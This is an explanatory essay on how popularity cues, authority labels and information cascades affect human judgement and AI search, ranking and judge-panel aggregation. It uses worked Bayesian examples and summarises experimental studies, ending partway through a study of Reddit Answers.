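# Social Proof and Popularity Cues in AI Systems That Combine Evidence

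## When popularity is evidence and when it is not

Social proof means treating what other people do or approve of as evidence of what is true or good. The psychologist Robert Cialdini made the term well known as one of six principles of persuasion. The W. P. Carey School's *The gentle science of persuasion, part three* (2007) describes one of his studies, in which hotels tried different signs asking guests to reuse their towels. A sign saying that most guests who had stayed in the room had reused theirs worked much better than the others. Cialdini holds that the effect grows with the number of other people and their similarity to the person deciding.

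AI systems now handle signs of popularity and authority on people's behalf. An aggregating system, such as an AI search assistant, a shopping agent or a panel of language models that votes, combines many sources or judgements into one ranking, answer or decision. It encounters popularity cues, which are visible signs of attention or approval such as likes, votes, ratings, review counts and followers. It also encounters authority labels, which state who stands behind a claim ("expert", a journal's name, a government agency) without giving the supporting evidence. These cues are sometimes good evidence and sometimes not evidence, and the number beside a post looks the same in both cases.

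People follow crowds for two reasons, which Deutsch and Gerard distinguished in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Normative influence is pressure to meet someone's expectations. Informational influence is accepting what another person reports "as evidence about reality". In their experiment, 101 students matched the lengths of lines while the other participants, by arrangement, gave the same wrong answer on 24 of 36 trials. Students who answered by pressing a button behind a partition still made about 5.9 errors in the crowd's direction. Similar students who were told they belonged to a team competing for theatre tickets made 12.5. The lines were the same, so the extra errors look like normative influence. Informational influence is more defensible. Deutsch and Gerard remark that a person with closed eyes might safely stake their life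 on a unanimous group's report, since such groups have usually been right before.

### One question, from search to answer

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant which of two bicycle lights, the Alder or the Birch, runs longer on one charge. A forum post with 1,000 upvotes names the Alder. On a hobby page with few visitors, the writer describes charging both lights, timing how long each ran and finding that the Birch lasted longer. That finding is verified evidence, meaning a claim that someone has checked against a primary record, a measurement or a reproducible test.

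Retrieval selects the documents or posts that a language model will read before it answers. If the search index favours pages with many clicks or votes, it will return a popular forum post but may miss a bench test. The model can't make up for the missing page by reading the others carefully.

Ranking puts the retrieved items in order. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), language models from three providers ranked posts from the text alone, and then again with platform metadata, which can include like and follower counts. With text alone, features of the content explained most of the variation in what the models picked. Order also matters a good deal to human readers. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) varied both the position of posts in a social media feed and whether the feed displayed upvotes and comment counts. Displaying the counts had no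 statistically significant effect on which posts people chose, although the interval around the estimate was wide (from 23% lower odds to 63% higher). In the feed without counts, posts in places six to ten had significantly lower odds of selection than the post in first place. So where votes set the order, popularity can influence readers through position even if they never look at the counts.

The model then reads the pages and any labels attached to them. Shopping agents, for instance, read product cards, and *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tests cards with sales phrases that range from "A popular choice." to a claim of 100,000 customers. Models also read authority labels at this stage, and nobody has to prove them. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models adopted a wrong arithmetic answer more often when the prompt attributed it to a tool rather than to the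 user. A user who wrote that a calculator had shown the value also had more influence than one who wrote only that they believed it, although the user could have made the claim without using a calculator.

In the last stage, synthesis, the system writes a single answer. If four retrieved pages repeat the forum post, the summary may report that most sources favour the Alder. Some pipelines also collect judgements from several models or human reviewers before deciding. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) describes this as aggregating multiple "voices". The tally of these voices is then a popularity cue that the system itself created.

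Popularity can also influence a model's answer when the page shows no popularity cue, and hiding upvotes would not prevent this. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) scored the answer options in multiple-choice questions by their popularity on Wikipedia, and checked the scores against signs of how familiar each option was to 22 models. It measures bias as the average popularity of the options a model picks minus that of the correct options. A positive value means that the models favor popular options over correct ones.

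Social cues still help users filter results. *SoulSeek* (2026), a prototype AI search tool that lets users choose which social cues shape their results, increased users' trust in the results and their sense of direction as they searched, though greater trust does not mean the results were more accurate.

### Cue effects and override errors

A cue effect is a change in a system's choice when only the cue changes and the content stays the same. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tests for this cleanly by swapping the displayed sources within pairs of items (products, places to stay, scholarly papers) without changing their titles or contents. It also balances position, so a preference for particular content or for the first slot would average out to zero. Models selected the same item more often when it was shown with the favoured source.

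That result shows that the source name affected the models' choices, but not whether they chose badly. Two papers on one topic may be equally good, in which case preferring the one from the better-known journal does no harm. The journal's name may even be evidence of quality, if its referees catch mistakes. Similarly, a shopper who can't test two lights and buys the one with better reviews shows a cue effect, but the choice is probably sensible.

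An override error is a cue effect that moves the system from a correct or better-supported option to a worse one. Identifying one requires an answer key and the same system's answer without the cue. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) has both. It tests the same model before and after a cue on 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 in each of five language settings. Four of the cues state that a majority, a subject expert, another AI assistant or a student picked a particular wrong option. A filler sentence of similar length, with no social content, serves as a control. A model makes an override error if it answers correctly without the cue and then switches to the wrong option that the majority supposedly chose. In the English cues, the student "guessed" while the others "chose", so a difference between the student and expert results may partly reflect the verb.

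A proven override error does not show that the system should have ignored the cue. Suppose that on a yes-or-no task, a system working alone is right 55% of the time and an independent cue is right 80% of the time. In 100 questions, the system will be right and the cue wrong on about 11, and the cue will be right and the system wrong on about 36. A system that always follows the cue will therefore make about 11 override errors but get about 25 more answers right than it would alone. An experiment that supplies only wrong cues would record the 11 errors and leave out the 36 corrections. It can show that a model is vulnerable, but measuring the net effect also requires correct cues, in realistic proportions.

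### What a single vote is worth

Comparing votes with a bench test requires a common scale. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, describes one that Alan Turing used for codebreaking. Evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a factor, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Statisticians call this factor the Bayes factor or, in simple cases like the ones here, the likelihood ratio. Its logarithm is the "weight of evidence", a name the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used in 1878. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the weights of independent signals simply add up:

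log(final odds) = log(starting odds) + log(ratio of signal 1) + log(ratio of signal 2) + ...

Turing measured the weights in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm. I. J. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive. A logarithmic scale also separates changes that look similar as percentages. In an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a fall in credibility from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million is about 13.3 bits (base-2 units), while a fall from 11% to 10% is about 0.15 bits.

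If the two lights start at even odds and each upvoter is right 60% of the time, whichever light really lasts longer, one upvote for the Alder has a ratio of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, or 1.8 decibans. If a bench test like the hobbyist's is right 95% of the time, its ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, or 12.8 decibans. Seven independent votes multiply to 17.1 and eight to 25.6, so the Alder needs a lead of eight independent votes over the Birch to outweigh the test. Even then, the odds for the Alder are only 25.6 to 19, a probability of about 57%.

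Eight is not many. Forty independent voters who are right 60% of the time will produce a margin of eight on average, and a thousand will produce a margin of about 200, against which one bench test counts for nothing. Anyone inclined to dismiss upvotes on principle should find this uncomfortable. The arithmetic rests on two assumptions, though. Each vote has to depend on the truth, and each has to be independent of the others. (Finding out whether 60% and 95% are the right figures for a given source is a separate problem.)

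Likes often fail the first assumption. Suppose 3% of readers like a post about bicycle lights because it made them laugh, and would have liked it whether or not its claim was true. Each like then has a likelihood ratio of 0.03/0.03 = 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so even a million such likes add no evidence about the claim.

Likes could also be more common on false claims than on true ones, in which case the likelihood ratio would be below 1 and more likes should lower confidence. *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (2026) offers suggestive evidence of this from the Chinese platform Weibo. Posts that its classifier flagged for rhetorical distortion received about 22% more likes and 20% more reposts than other posts by the same account, after adjusting for length. The comparison is observational, and distorted rhetoric can accompany a true claim, so we can't derive a likelihood ratio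 for falsehood from it. It is still a reason to doubt that likes track the quality of an argument.

Copying breaks the second assumption. If one person judged the lights and 999 others repeated the verdict without looking, the repeats would have appeared whether the first judgement was right or wrong, so each has a ratio of 1. The thousand votes together still have a ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability that the Alder is better from 50% to 60%. A system that treated the votes as independent would multiply their ratios and get odds of about 10^176 to 1. Such copying can happen even when everyone in the forum acts sensibly, since in an information cascade each person copies earlier choices for good reasons.

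### The case for listening to crowds

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 supports counting votes when a group chooses between two options by majority. If the members vote independently and each has the same probability above one half of being right, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 68% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If each member's probability of being right is below one half, larger groups do worse.

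Weak voters can be worth including even when much better ones are available. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) considers two people who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one strong member deciding alone. The best rule is right 92.7% of the time. It weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. This is the weight of evidence again, and the rule is optimal when votes are independent and the starting odds are even. Under this rule, the two strong members decide when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when they don't. Discarding those three would lower accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, so ignoring a crowd can be an error too. In some groups, though, the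 rule gives weaker members no influence. If the accuracies are 55%, 60% and 70%, the third member should decide alone.

Condorcet's independence premise is hard to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it does not make their votes statistically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) attributes the remaining dependence to common causes such as shared evidence and shared ways of thinking. Everyone on the bicycle forum may have read the manufacturer's specification sheet. If the sheet is wrong, they will tend to be wrong together, even if they vote privately.

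The entry's more realistic version of the theorem repairs this premise. Adding members still helps, but reliability levels off at the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth (plus half the probability that they are neutral). If specification sheets mislead one time in five, even an enormous forum that relies on them is right at most 80% of the time. Its verdict has a ratio of 4, compared with 19 for the bench test. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who proved a theorem of this kind, describe large crowds as "fallible but better than small groups".

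### Votes that share their mistakes

Most real crowds fall somewhere between full independence and pure copying. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a size for that smaller number. The average of n independent votes has a variance of v/n, where v is the variance of one vote. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The number of independent votes with the same variance is therefore

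effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between votes is 0.2, ten votes carry about as much information as 3.6 independent ones, a hundred as much as 4.8, and a thousand as much as five. The limit is 1/r, where r is the correlation, so more votes would never carry more information than five independent ones. If five independent upvoters all chose the Alder, their combined ratio would be 7.6, and the bench test would still outweigh it.

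The formula describes the variance of an average, so it is only a guide to whether a majority is right. Suppose that one time in five the whole forum copies a single voter, and the rest of the time all thousand people vote independently, with each voter always 60% accurate. The correlation between any two votes is 0.2, so the effective number of voters is five. Five independent voters would give a correct majority 68% of the time, but this forum gives one about 92% of the time, because its majority is almost never wrong when people vote independently. A larger margin can also be weaker evidence. A 600 to 400 split can only come from independent voting and is close to proof, whereas a unanimous vote almost certainly comes from copying and has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Shapley and Grofman give a more extreme example, in which one of three voters is certain to be wrong but nobody knows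 which, so if all three agree, they must all be wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A label counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, so the answer key was itself a crowd's opinion. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation where judges with the same individual error patterns voted independently. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, or odds of about 10 to 1. That is weaker evidence than one bench test, although the comparison is rough because the task had three labels rather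 than two.

Using more accurate models does not remove the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three newer models from three different companies as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three judges together are worth 1.4 independent votes. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

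Panels can still be useful when their members share errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every one of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more than a new prompt did. Hossain and colleagues warn that their effective number does not predict how accurate a majority will be. They also built a selector that uses a small set of trusted examples to choose between plain majority voting and rules that adjust for shared errors. On eight outside datasets about factual accuracy, it chose the plain majority every time.

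## How early votes shape later ones

People who read the same specification sheet can make the same mistake without communicating. Voters on a website can also copy one another, because most sites show the running count before people vote. A count that grows this way can be wrong before any AI system reads it, even if every voter is honest and reasons well.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how early choices can shape later ones. A person is in an information cascade when earlier people's choices outweigh the person's own information, so that it makes sense to copy them whatever that information is. One of the paper's examples is a manuscript that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who hears about the rejections has a reason to be harder on the manuscript. If that referee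 rejects it too, a referee at a fourth journal will have three rejections to consider.

### From two votes to a thousand

Suppose members of the bicycle forum vote one at a time on which light runs longer, the Alder or the Birch. At the start, the two are equally likely to be the longer-running light. Each member has run a rough home test that picks the right light 70% of the time, and the tests are independent. Members can see earlier votes but not the test results behind them. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of thirty years of research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call the first three people in such a sequence Ann, Bob and Carol.

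Ann has nothing to go on except her own test, so she votes with it. Say she votes for the Alder.

Bob can tell from Ann's vote what her test showed. If his own test also favours the Alder, he votes for the Alder. If it favours the Birch, the two tests cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Carol now sees two votes for the Alder. If the Alder is better, this could have happened in two ways. Both tests may have been right (0.7 × 0.7), or Ann's was right, Bob's was wrong and his coin came up Alder (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5). The total is 0.595. If the Birch is better, the same steps give 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195. The two votes therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.595/0.195, or about 3.05. Carol's own test has a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Even if her test favours the Birch, the odds favour the Alder by 3.05 to 2.33, a probability of 57%, so she votes for the Alder whatever her test showed.

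Dan votes next. He can follow this reasoning, so he learns nothing from Carol's vote. That leaves him in the same position she was in, so he also votes for the Alder, as does everyone after him.

Bob would have voted for the Birch instead only if his test result had differed from Ann's. Carol would then have ignored both their votes and chosen as if she were the first voter.

So if the Alder is better, the first two voters start a correct cascade 59.5% of the time and a wrong one 19.5% of the time. The remaining 21% of the time they disagree, and the next two voters face the same chances. Correct and wrong cascades therefore end up in the proportion 59.5 to 19.5, which means that 75.3% are right and 24.7% are wrong. The chance that ten people vote without starting a cascade is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%. For private tests of any accuracy p,

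probability of a correct cascade = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

The alternative is to have 100 people vote in private and count the votes, tossing a coin if they tie.

| Accuracy of each person's test | One person is wrong | The cascade is wrong | A majority of 100 independent people is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 36.8% | 2.2% |
| 70% | 30% | 24.7% | 0.002% |
| 80% | 20% | 14.3% | under 0.001% |
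| 90% | 10% | 6.0% | under 0.001% |

When private tests are 70% accurate, watching everyone else vote improves accuracy by only about five percentage points over judging alone. Perfect pooling would improve it by 30, so voting in the forum achieves about 18% of the possible gain. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues shows that this share is always below one half and falls towards zero as the private tests get noisier.

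### What the count is worth

A thousand votes from a cascade together have a likelihood ratio of about 3, the same as the two votes that started it. The hobbyist's bench test has a ratio of 19.

If the hobbyist publishes the test after the thousandth vote for the Alder, readers who understand how the count arose will put the odds at 19 to 3.05 in favour of the Birch. Even a member whose home test favoured the Alder should then vote for the Birch. Bikhchandani and his co-authors call cascades fragile because they rest on so little information that a small amount of public evidence can reverse them.

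People may readily change how they vote, but the total changes slowly because it still includes the old votes. If every later member read the bench test and voted for the Birch, the Alder would still lead until another thousand people had voted, and any reader or program that went by the total would keep choosing it. A system that counted only votes cast after the test appeared would switch to the Birch at once.

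The order in which people vote can decide the outcome. If the first two members have tests that favour the Alder and the next two have tests that favour the Birch, the whole forum settles on the Alder. With the order reversed, it settles on the Birch, even though the evidence is the same.

An early voter with slightly better information can make the forum less accurate. If Ann's test is 71% accurate and everyone knows it, Bob and everyone after him will follow her even when their own tests disagree. The forum is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75.3% when Ann's test was no better than anyone else's. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, and some courts still do something similar.

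The 25% figure also depends on Bob tossing a coin. If Bob, and everyone else who faced a tie, trusted their own test instead, two matching votes would always reflect two matching tests. Only 15.5% of cascades would then be wrong, so later voters would be misled less often.

Finally, the model depends on votes being coarse. If members could post any percentage, Ann would write "70% Alder" and everyone could infer her test result. But adding one more option can make votes less informative. Suppose members rate the claim "the Alder lasts longer" as 0, ½ or 1, and want to minimise the square of the distance between their rating and the truth. If Ann's test favours the Alder, a rating of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.3, because her test is wrong 30% of the time. A rating of ½ has a penalty of 0.25 whatever the truth, so she chooses ½. She would have chosen the same rating if her test had favoured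 the Birch. Bob therefore learns nothing from her rating, and he also chooses ½. If the only options were 0 and 1, Ann's rating would have revealed her test result.

### People who have evidence of their own

The most famous experiments on conformity are a poor guide to whether people actually behave like Carol. In Solomon Asch's line-matching studies of the 1950s, whose method Deutsch and Gerard adapted, about a third of answers followed a unanimous group that was plainly wrong, although people judging alone hardly ever made such mistakes. But Asch's participants had to answer aloud in front of the group, and someone who clicks an arrow anonymously is under much less pressure to fit in.

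Economists test cascades more directly by giving each participant a private signal, showing them what earlier participants guessed, and paying them for guessing correctly. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran an early version in which people guessed which of two urns a ball came from, and observed cascades in 41 of 56 rounds.

But across many such experiments, people copy too little. Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 of them in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* Participants would have earned the most by going against their own signal whenever it was more likely wrong than right, but on average they did so only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, they earned 53% of the possible payoffs, little more than they would have by choosing at random.

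Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on Weizsäcker's paper with the same title, *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, agreed about the direction of the bias but not its size. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had set it and told the participants what it was. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel used the true values and a dataset of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, which overlaps with his by about 95%. They found that participants followed others 60% of the time when they should have, compared with 44% in his analysis. Participants earned 87% of what they could have, and gave up on their own signal at odds of about 1.6 to 1. Using the true values seems the fairer test, since participants had no reason to estimate numbers they already knew.

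On either estimate, Carol's odds of 1.3 to 1 are too low, and a typical participant in her place would vote with her own test more often than not. This makes her vote slightly less accurate, but Dan can learn something from it. A real forum whose members had all tested the lights should therefore do somewhat better than the table suggests.

Academic reviewers also seem to resist the influence of early opinions. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* tested whether the reviewer who opens a discussion sways the others. A more favourable reviewer was assigned to open the discussion of some papers, and a less favourable one to open the discussion of others. The openers' own final scores averaged 4.13 and 2.96, but the average across all reviewers was 3.47 in one group and 3.48 in the other.

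These results are encouraging only for crowds whose members have evidence of their own. The reviewers had formed a view of the paper before the discussion began, and the laboratory participants each had a signal whose accuracy they knew. Most people who upvote a post about bicycle lights have never timed a light, so they have no test result of their own to stick to.

### Counts and attention

Visible counts can also change which things people look at. The best evidence comes from music, where there are no correct answers. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the experiment usually known as the Music Lab, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose songs to play, rated each one from one to five stars,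 and could then download it.

One group saw only the names of the songs and bands, and the researchers used its downloads to measure each song's quality. The other participants could also see how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided these participants among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, which started at zero. This let the researchers watch the same market develop eight times.

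In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated in a few songs than in the group without counts. The most popular songs also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded songs at the top for participants who could see the download counts. Inequality and unpredictability both increased. The researchers describe the second layout as a stronger social signal, but it changed the position of the songs as well as the prominence of the counts, so some of the increase may have come from people starting at the top of the list.

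*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalyzes the data and separates the choice of which song to play from the choice of whether to download it afterward. Popularity affected only which songs people played. Once they had heard a song, they seem to have judged it for themselves.

If that holds more widely, a raw count largely measures exposure. Suppose 20,000 people read the forum post about the Alder and 1,000 of them upvote it, while 500 people read the hobbyist's page and 40 recommend it. The Alder wins by 25 to 1 on the count. Per reader, though, it loses, by 5% to 8%. (Neither rate reveals much about battery life unless the readers know something about it.)

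Salganik and Watts then tested whether false popularity could become real, in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). They inverted the songs' true popularity, so that unpopular songs appeared popular and vice versa, and let 12,207 participants listen and download. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run, so the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity. Participants downloaded fewer songs overall, as one would expect if the counts led them to worse songs that they then decided not to keep.

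The recovery of the best songs is encouraging, but people test a song whenever they play it, whereas reading a post about a battery doesn't test the battery. People may therefore be much less likely to reject a false claim with a high count than a bad song with one.

### One random vote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effect of a single vote by randomly manipulating the votes on new comments at a news-aggregation site similar to Reddit. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, some comments started at +1, some at −1, and a control group received no extra vote. When the paper came out in 2013, MIT News reported that the next person to view a comment with a random up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and that by the end such comments had average ratings 25% higher than those in the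 control group.

On an ordinary site, a comment with early up-votes may get more up-votes because it is good. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, gives this as the reason for randomising. A vote that a computer assigns at random is as likely to go to a bad comment as to a good one (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the extra 25% can't reflect the quality of the comments.

Unlike undeserved up-votes, undeserved down-votes did not leave comments with final scores significantly different from those in the control group. They attracted further down-votes, but also up-votes from people who apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly, and the two reactions cancelled out. Duncan Watts, who had worked on the Music Lab, suggested to MIT News that this difference might reflect a general preference for positive votes on the site rather than something true of people everywhere.

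The effect also depended on the subject. Herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or the site's "fun" category. Nobody has a good explanation for this pattern. The economist Matthew O. Jackson asked whether it depended on how subjective or emotional a topic is, but business does not seem more subjective than fun.

The random votes also suggest that counts affect more than attention. They drew more people into voting, but Taylor reports that they also changed the proportion of up-votes, even within the same groups of users. He and his co-authors conclude that some people changed their opinion. If so, dividing votes by readers removes only some of the distortion. The result may differ from the Music Lab's because an up-vote has no consequences for the voter, whereas people who download a song presumably want to hear it again.

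An early vote can also change how much evidence there is to find. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned anonymous upvotes to new questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and analysed 22,856 questions. Upvotes raise a question's rank, so more people see it. Over the next four weeks, 55.8% of control questions received a new answer, and the rate for upvoted questions was 8.9 percentage points higher. The upvotes may not explain all of that gap, because more of the control questions already had an answer when the researchers first recorded them. Among questions with no answer at that point, the gap was 7.9 points. A second upvote made no detectable difference, although the study was too small to rule out a modest one.

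This benefits the people who asked. Wachs and colleagues also found that they became 12.9% more likely to answer somebody else's question. But of two equally good questions, one may get a useful answer and the other none because of a vote that had nothing to do with their quality. Similarly, if nobody recommends the hobbyist's page early on, nobody may repeat the test, and a year later the page will still look like one person's unconfirmed claim.

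### Clicking and believing

None of this shows that people believe a claim because it has many likes. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) tested that directly in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*. They asked 1,000 people to rate, from 0 to 10, how accurate each of 21 political headlines was and how likely they would be to share it. Each headline came with a random level of likes, shares and comments (none, low, medium or high). The level had no significant effect on accuracy ratings (p = 0.19). Sharing ratings showed a weak trend (p = 0.069), but no two levels differed significantly.

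This null result is fairly convincing. With about 5,000 ratings at each level, a large average effect would probably have shown up. The participants could also be swayed, since those who also saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline moved their ratings strongly towards it.

*The Ranking Effect* reached a similar conclusion about belief. Its 585 participants looked at screenshots of ten posts from Reddit's feed of popular content, picked up to three they wanted to read, and rated posts for relevance, quality and whether they seemed misleading. Neither a post's position nor its visible counts had a statistically significant effect on these ratings. Position did affect what people picked, changing the odds by roughly 40% for posts in the lower half of the feed, yet only 27 participants named it as a reason for their choices.

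The counts in that experiment had no clear effect even on selection, but D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, found a strong one. Participants picked one article to open from a list of ten on each of four political topics. In the part of the study with visible counts, 204 people made 816 choices, and the researchers randomised both the order of the articles and the numbers of likes and shares. The counts mattered at least as much as the order. The article with the most likes drew 21% of the clicks and the one with the fewest drew 7.2%, while the top position drew 17.8% and the bottom one 7.8%. Each would have drawn about 10% if neither the counts nor the order had mattered.

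The two experiments may disagree because they were designed differently. D'Ignazi and colleagues deliberately varied the counts from a few likes to about a thousand, whereas every post in the Reddit experiment was already trending, so differences in popularity gave readers little information. The news articles on each topic also covered the same event, and the interface hid which outlet had published them, so participants had little to go on besides the headline, a coarse political label and the numbers. The Reddit feed mixed politics with jokes and cats, and personal taste strongly influenced what people picked. The odds that someone picked a post were 40% higher if they had listed its topic as an interest, and 110% higher if they regularly visited the community it came from.

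Counts therefore seem to have the most influence when people must choose a few items from many similar ones, the counts differ widely, and checking the items takes effort. They have less influence on people who already have evidence or strong tastes, and little on people who have just read a headline and must say whether it is true. The experiments compared here differ in several ways at once, so the comparisons can't show which condition matters most.

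In *Exposure to Social Engagement Metrics Increases Vulnerability to Misinformation* (2020), Avram, Micallef, Patil and Menczer used a game that simulates a news feed. Players could like, share or fact-check each article. When an article from a low-credibility source displayed high engagement, players were more likely to like or share it and less likely to fact-check it.

In Hoq and colleagues' experiment, engagement counts did not reliably change participants' belief in headlines or how likely they said they were to share them, so the contrast with Avram and colleagues' results is not simply one between belief and behaviour. Hoq and colleagues suggest that engagement numbers look arbitrary outside a familiar platform, but the simulated feed in Avram and colleagues' game was not a familiar platform either. A more plausible explanation is that Hoq's participants had to rate the accuracy of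 every headline, which may have prompted them to think about accuracy before sharing. In the game, checking was optional. High counts may do harm mainly by persuading people that they don't need to check, in which case an experiment that makes everyone check will miss the effect. Randomising both the counts and the accuracy question within one feed would test this.

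## How votes decide what an AI summary draws on

Someone who reads a popular claim without checking it may still scroll down and come across a correction. A language model summarising the page can use that correction only if the retriever has selected it. The retriever scores documents or comments and passes the few with the highest scores to the model.

This limits how much a better model can help. Suppose the retriever finds a page with the right answer for 40% of questions, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time when it has that page and 30% of the time when it doesn't. It will answer 54% of all questions correctly (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3). A model that always answered correctly when it had the page would raise the figure to 58%. Keeping the old model and doubling the retriever's success rate would raise it to 78%.

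Votes can affect what a system retrieves in several ways. An index may omit pages with little traffic, a retriever may use vote counts directly, or a system may read only the comments that a site displays first. All of these put evidence posted late at a disadvantage, because votes take time to accumulate.

### A correction that arrives nine hours late

Suppose someone on the bicycle forum asks which light runs longer on one charge, and another member immediately answers that it's the Alder. The thread is on the forum's front page, where 1,000 people an hour read it. The answer gains 50 votes an hour for nine hours, or 450 in all. The thread then drops off the front page, and its readership falls to 100 an hour. At that point the hobbyist posts a correction saying it's the Birch, with a link to the bench test. The correction gains 5 votes an hour for the next 38 hours, or 190 in all. For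 simplicity, assume the early answer gains no more votes.

After 47 hours, the early answer has 450 votes and the correction has 190. At its current pace, the correction would need another 52 hours to catch up. Until then, an AI system that reads only the top comment in each thread will recommend the Alder.

Yet the correction did better among the people who saw it. All 12,800 readers saw the early answer because it was at the top. If half of the later readers scrolled down to the correction, 1,900 people saw it.

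| Ranking rule | Early answer | Correction | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total votes | 450 | 190 | Early answer |
| Votes per view of the thread | 3.5% | 1.5% | Early answer |
| Votes per view of the comment | 3.5% | 10% | Correction |

Counting votes per view of the thread doesn't help, since it divides both totals by the same number. To judge late evidence fairly, the site has to know or estimate how many people saw each comment.

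It also has to account for comments that few readers have seen. A comment with one vote from two readers has a rate of 50%, which would put it above everything else. One remedy is to add 100 imaginary readers to each comment's record and assume that four of them voted for it. The rate for the comment with one vote then falls to 4.9%, while the correction's rate barely changes, to 9.7%. Under this rule, the correction would have taken the lead within an hour of being posted, when it had 5 votes from 50 readers.

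Counting votes per view removes the head start, but it doesn't make the votes better evidence about batteries. A late joke that 10% of its readers upvoted would score as high as the correction. The late readers may also differ from the early ones, for example because they found the thread by searching for the product. And people can still copy the votes they see, as the experiment with random up-votes showed.

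### Ten thousand questions for Reddit Answers

In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied these effects in a working product, Reddit's AI search tool Reddit Answers. Reddit is a discussion site where members vote comments up or down. Reddit Answers retrieves posts and comments from across the site and writes a single answer that quotes some of them.

The researchers collected a year of posts from 20 communities where people ask for advice about money, health, law, work and similar subjects. Ten were large (median 3.5 million subscribers) and ten were smaller (median 210,000). Reddit Answers refused about three-quarters of the posts when they were submitted whole, so the researchers used a language model to condense each post into a short question, which gave them 500 questions per community, or 10,000 in all. They put every question to the tool three times,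 about five hours apart, and then downloaded the 337,690 threads that the 30,000 answers listed as sources. The threads contained 14.68 million comments.

When the researchers repeated questions from the large communities, two runs of the same question returned exactly the same sources 42% of the time. The answers were nearly identical in 90% of those pairs, but in only one of the 8,657 pairs whose sources differed. The figures for the smaller communities were less stable but followed the same pattern. Most of the variation between runs therefore comes from retrieval, and the writing step adds very little.

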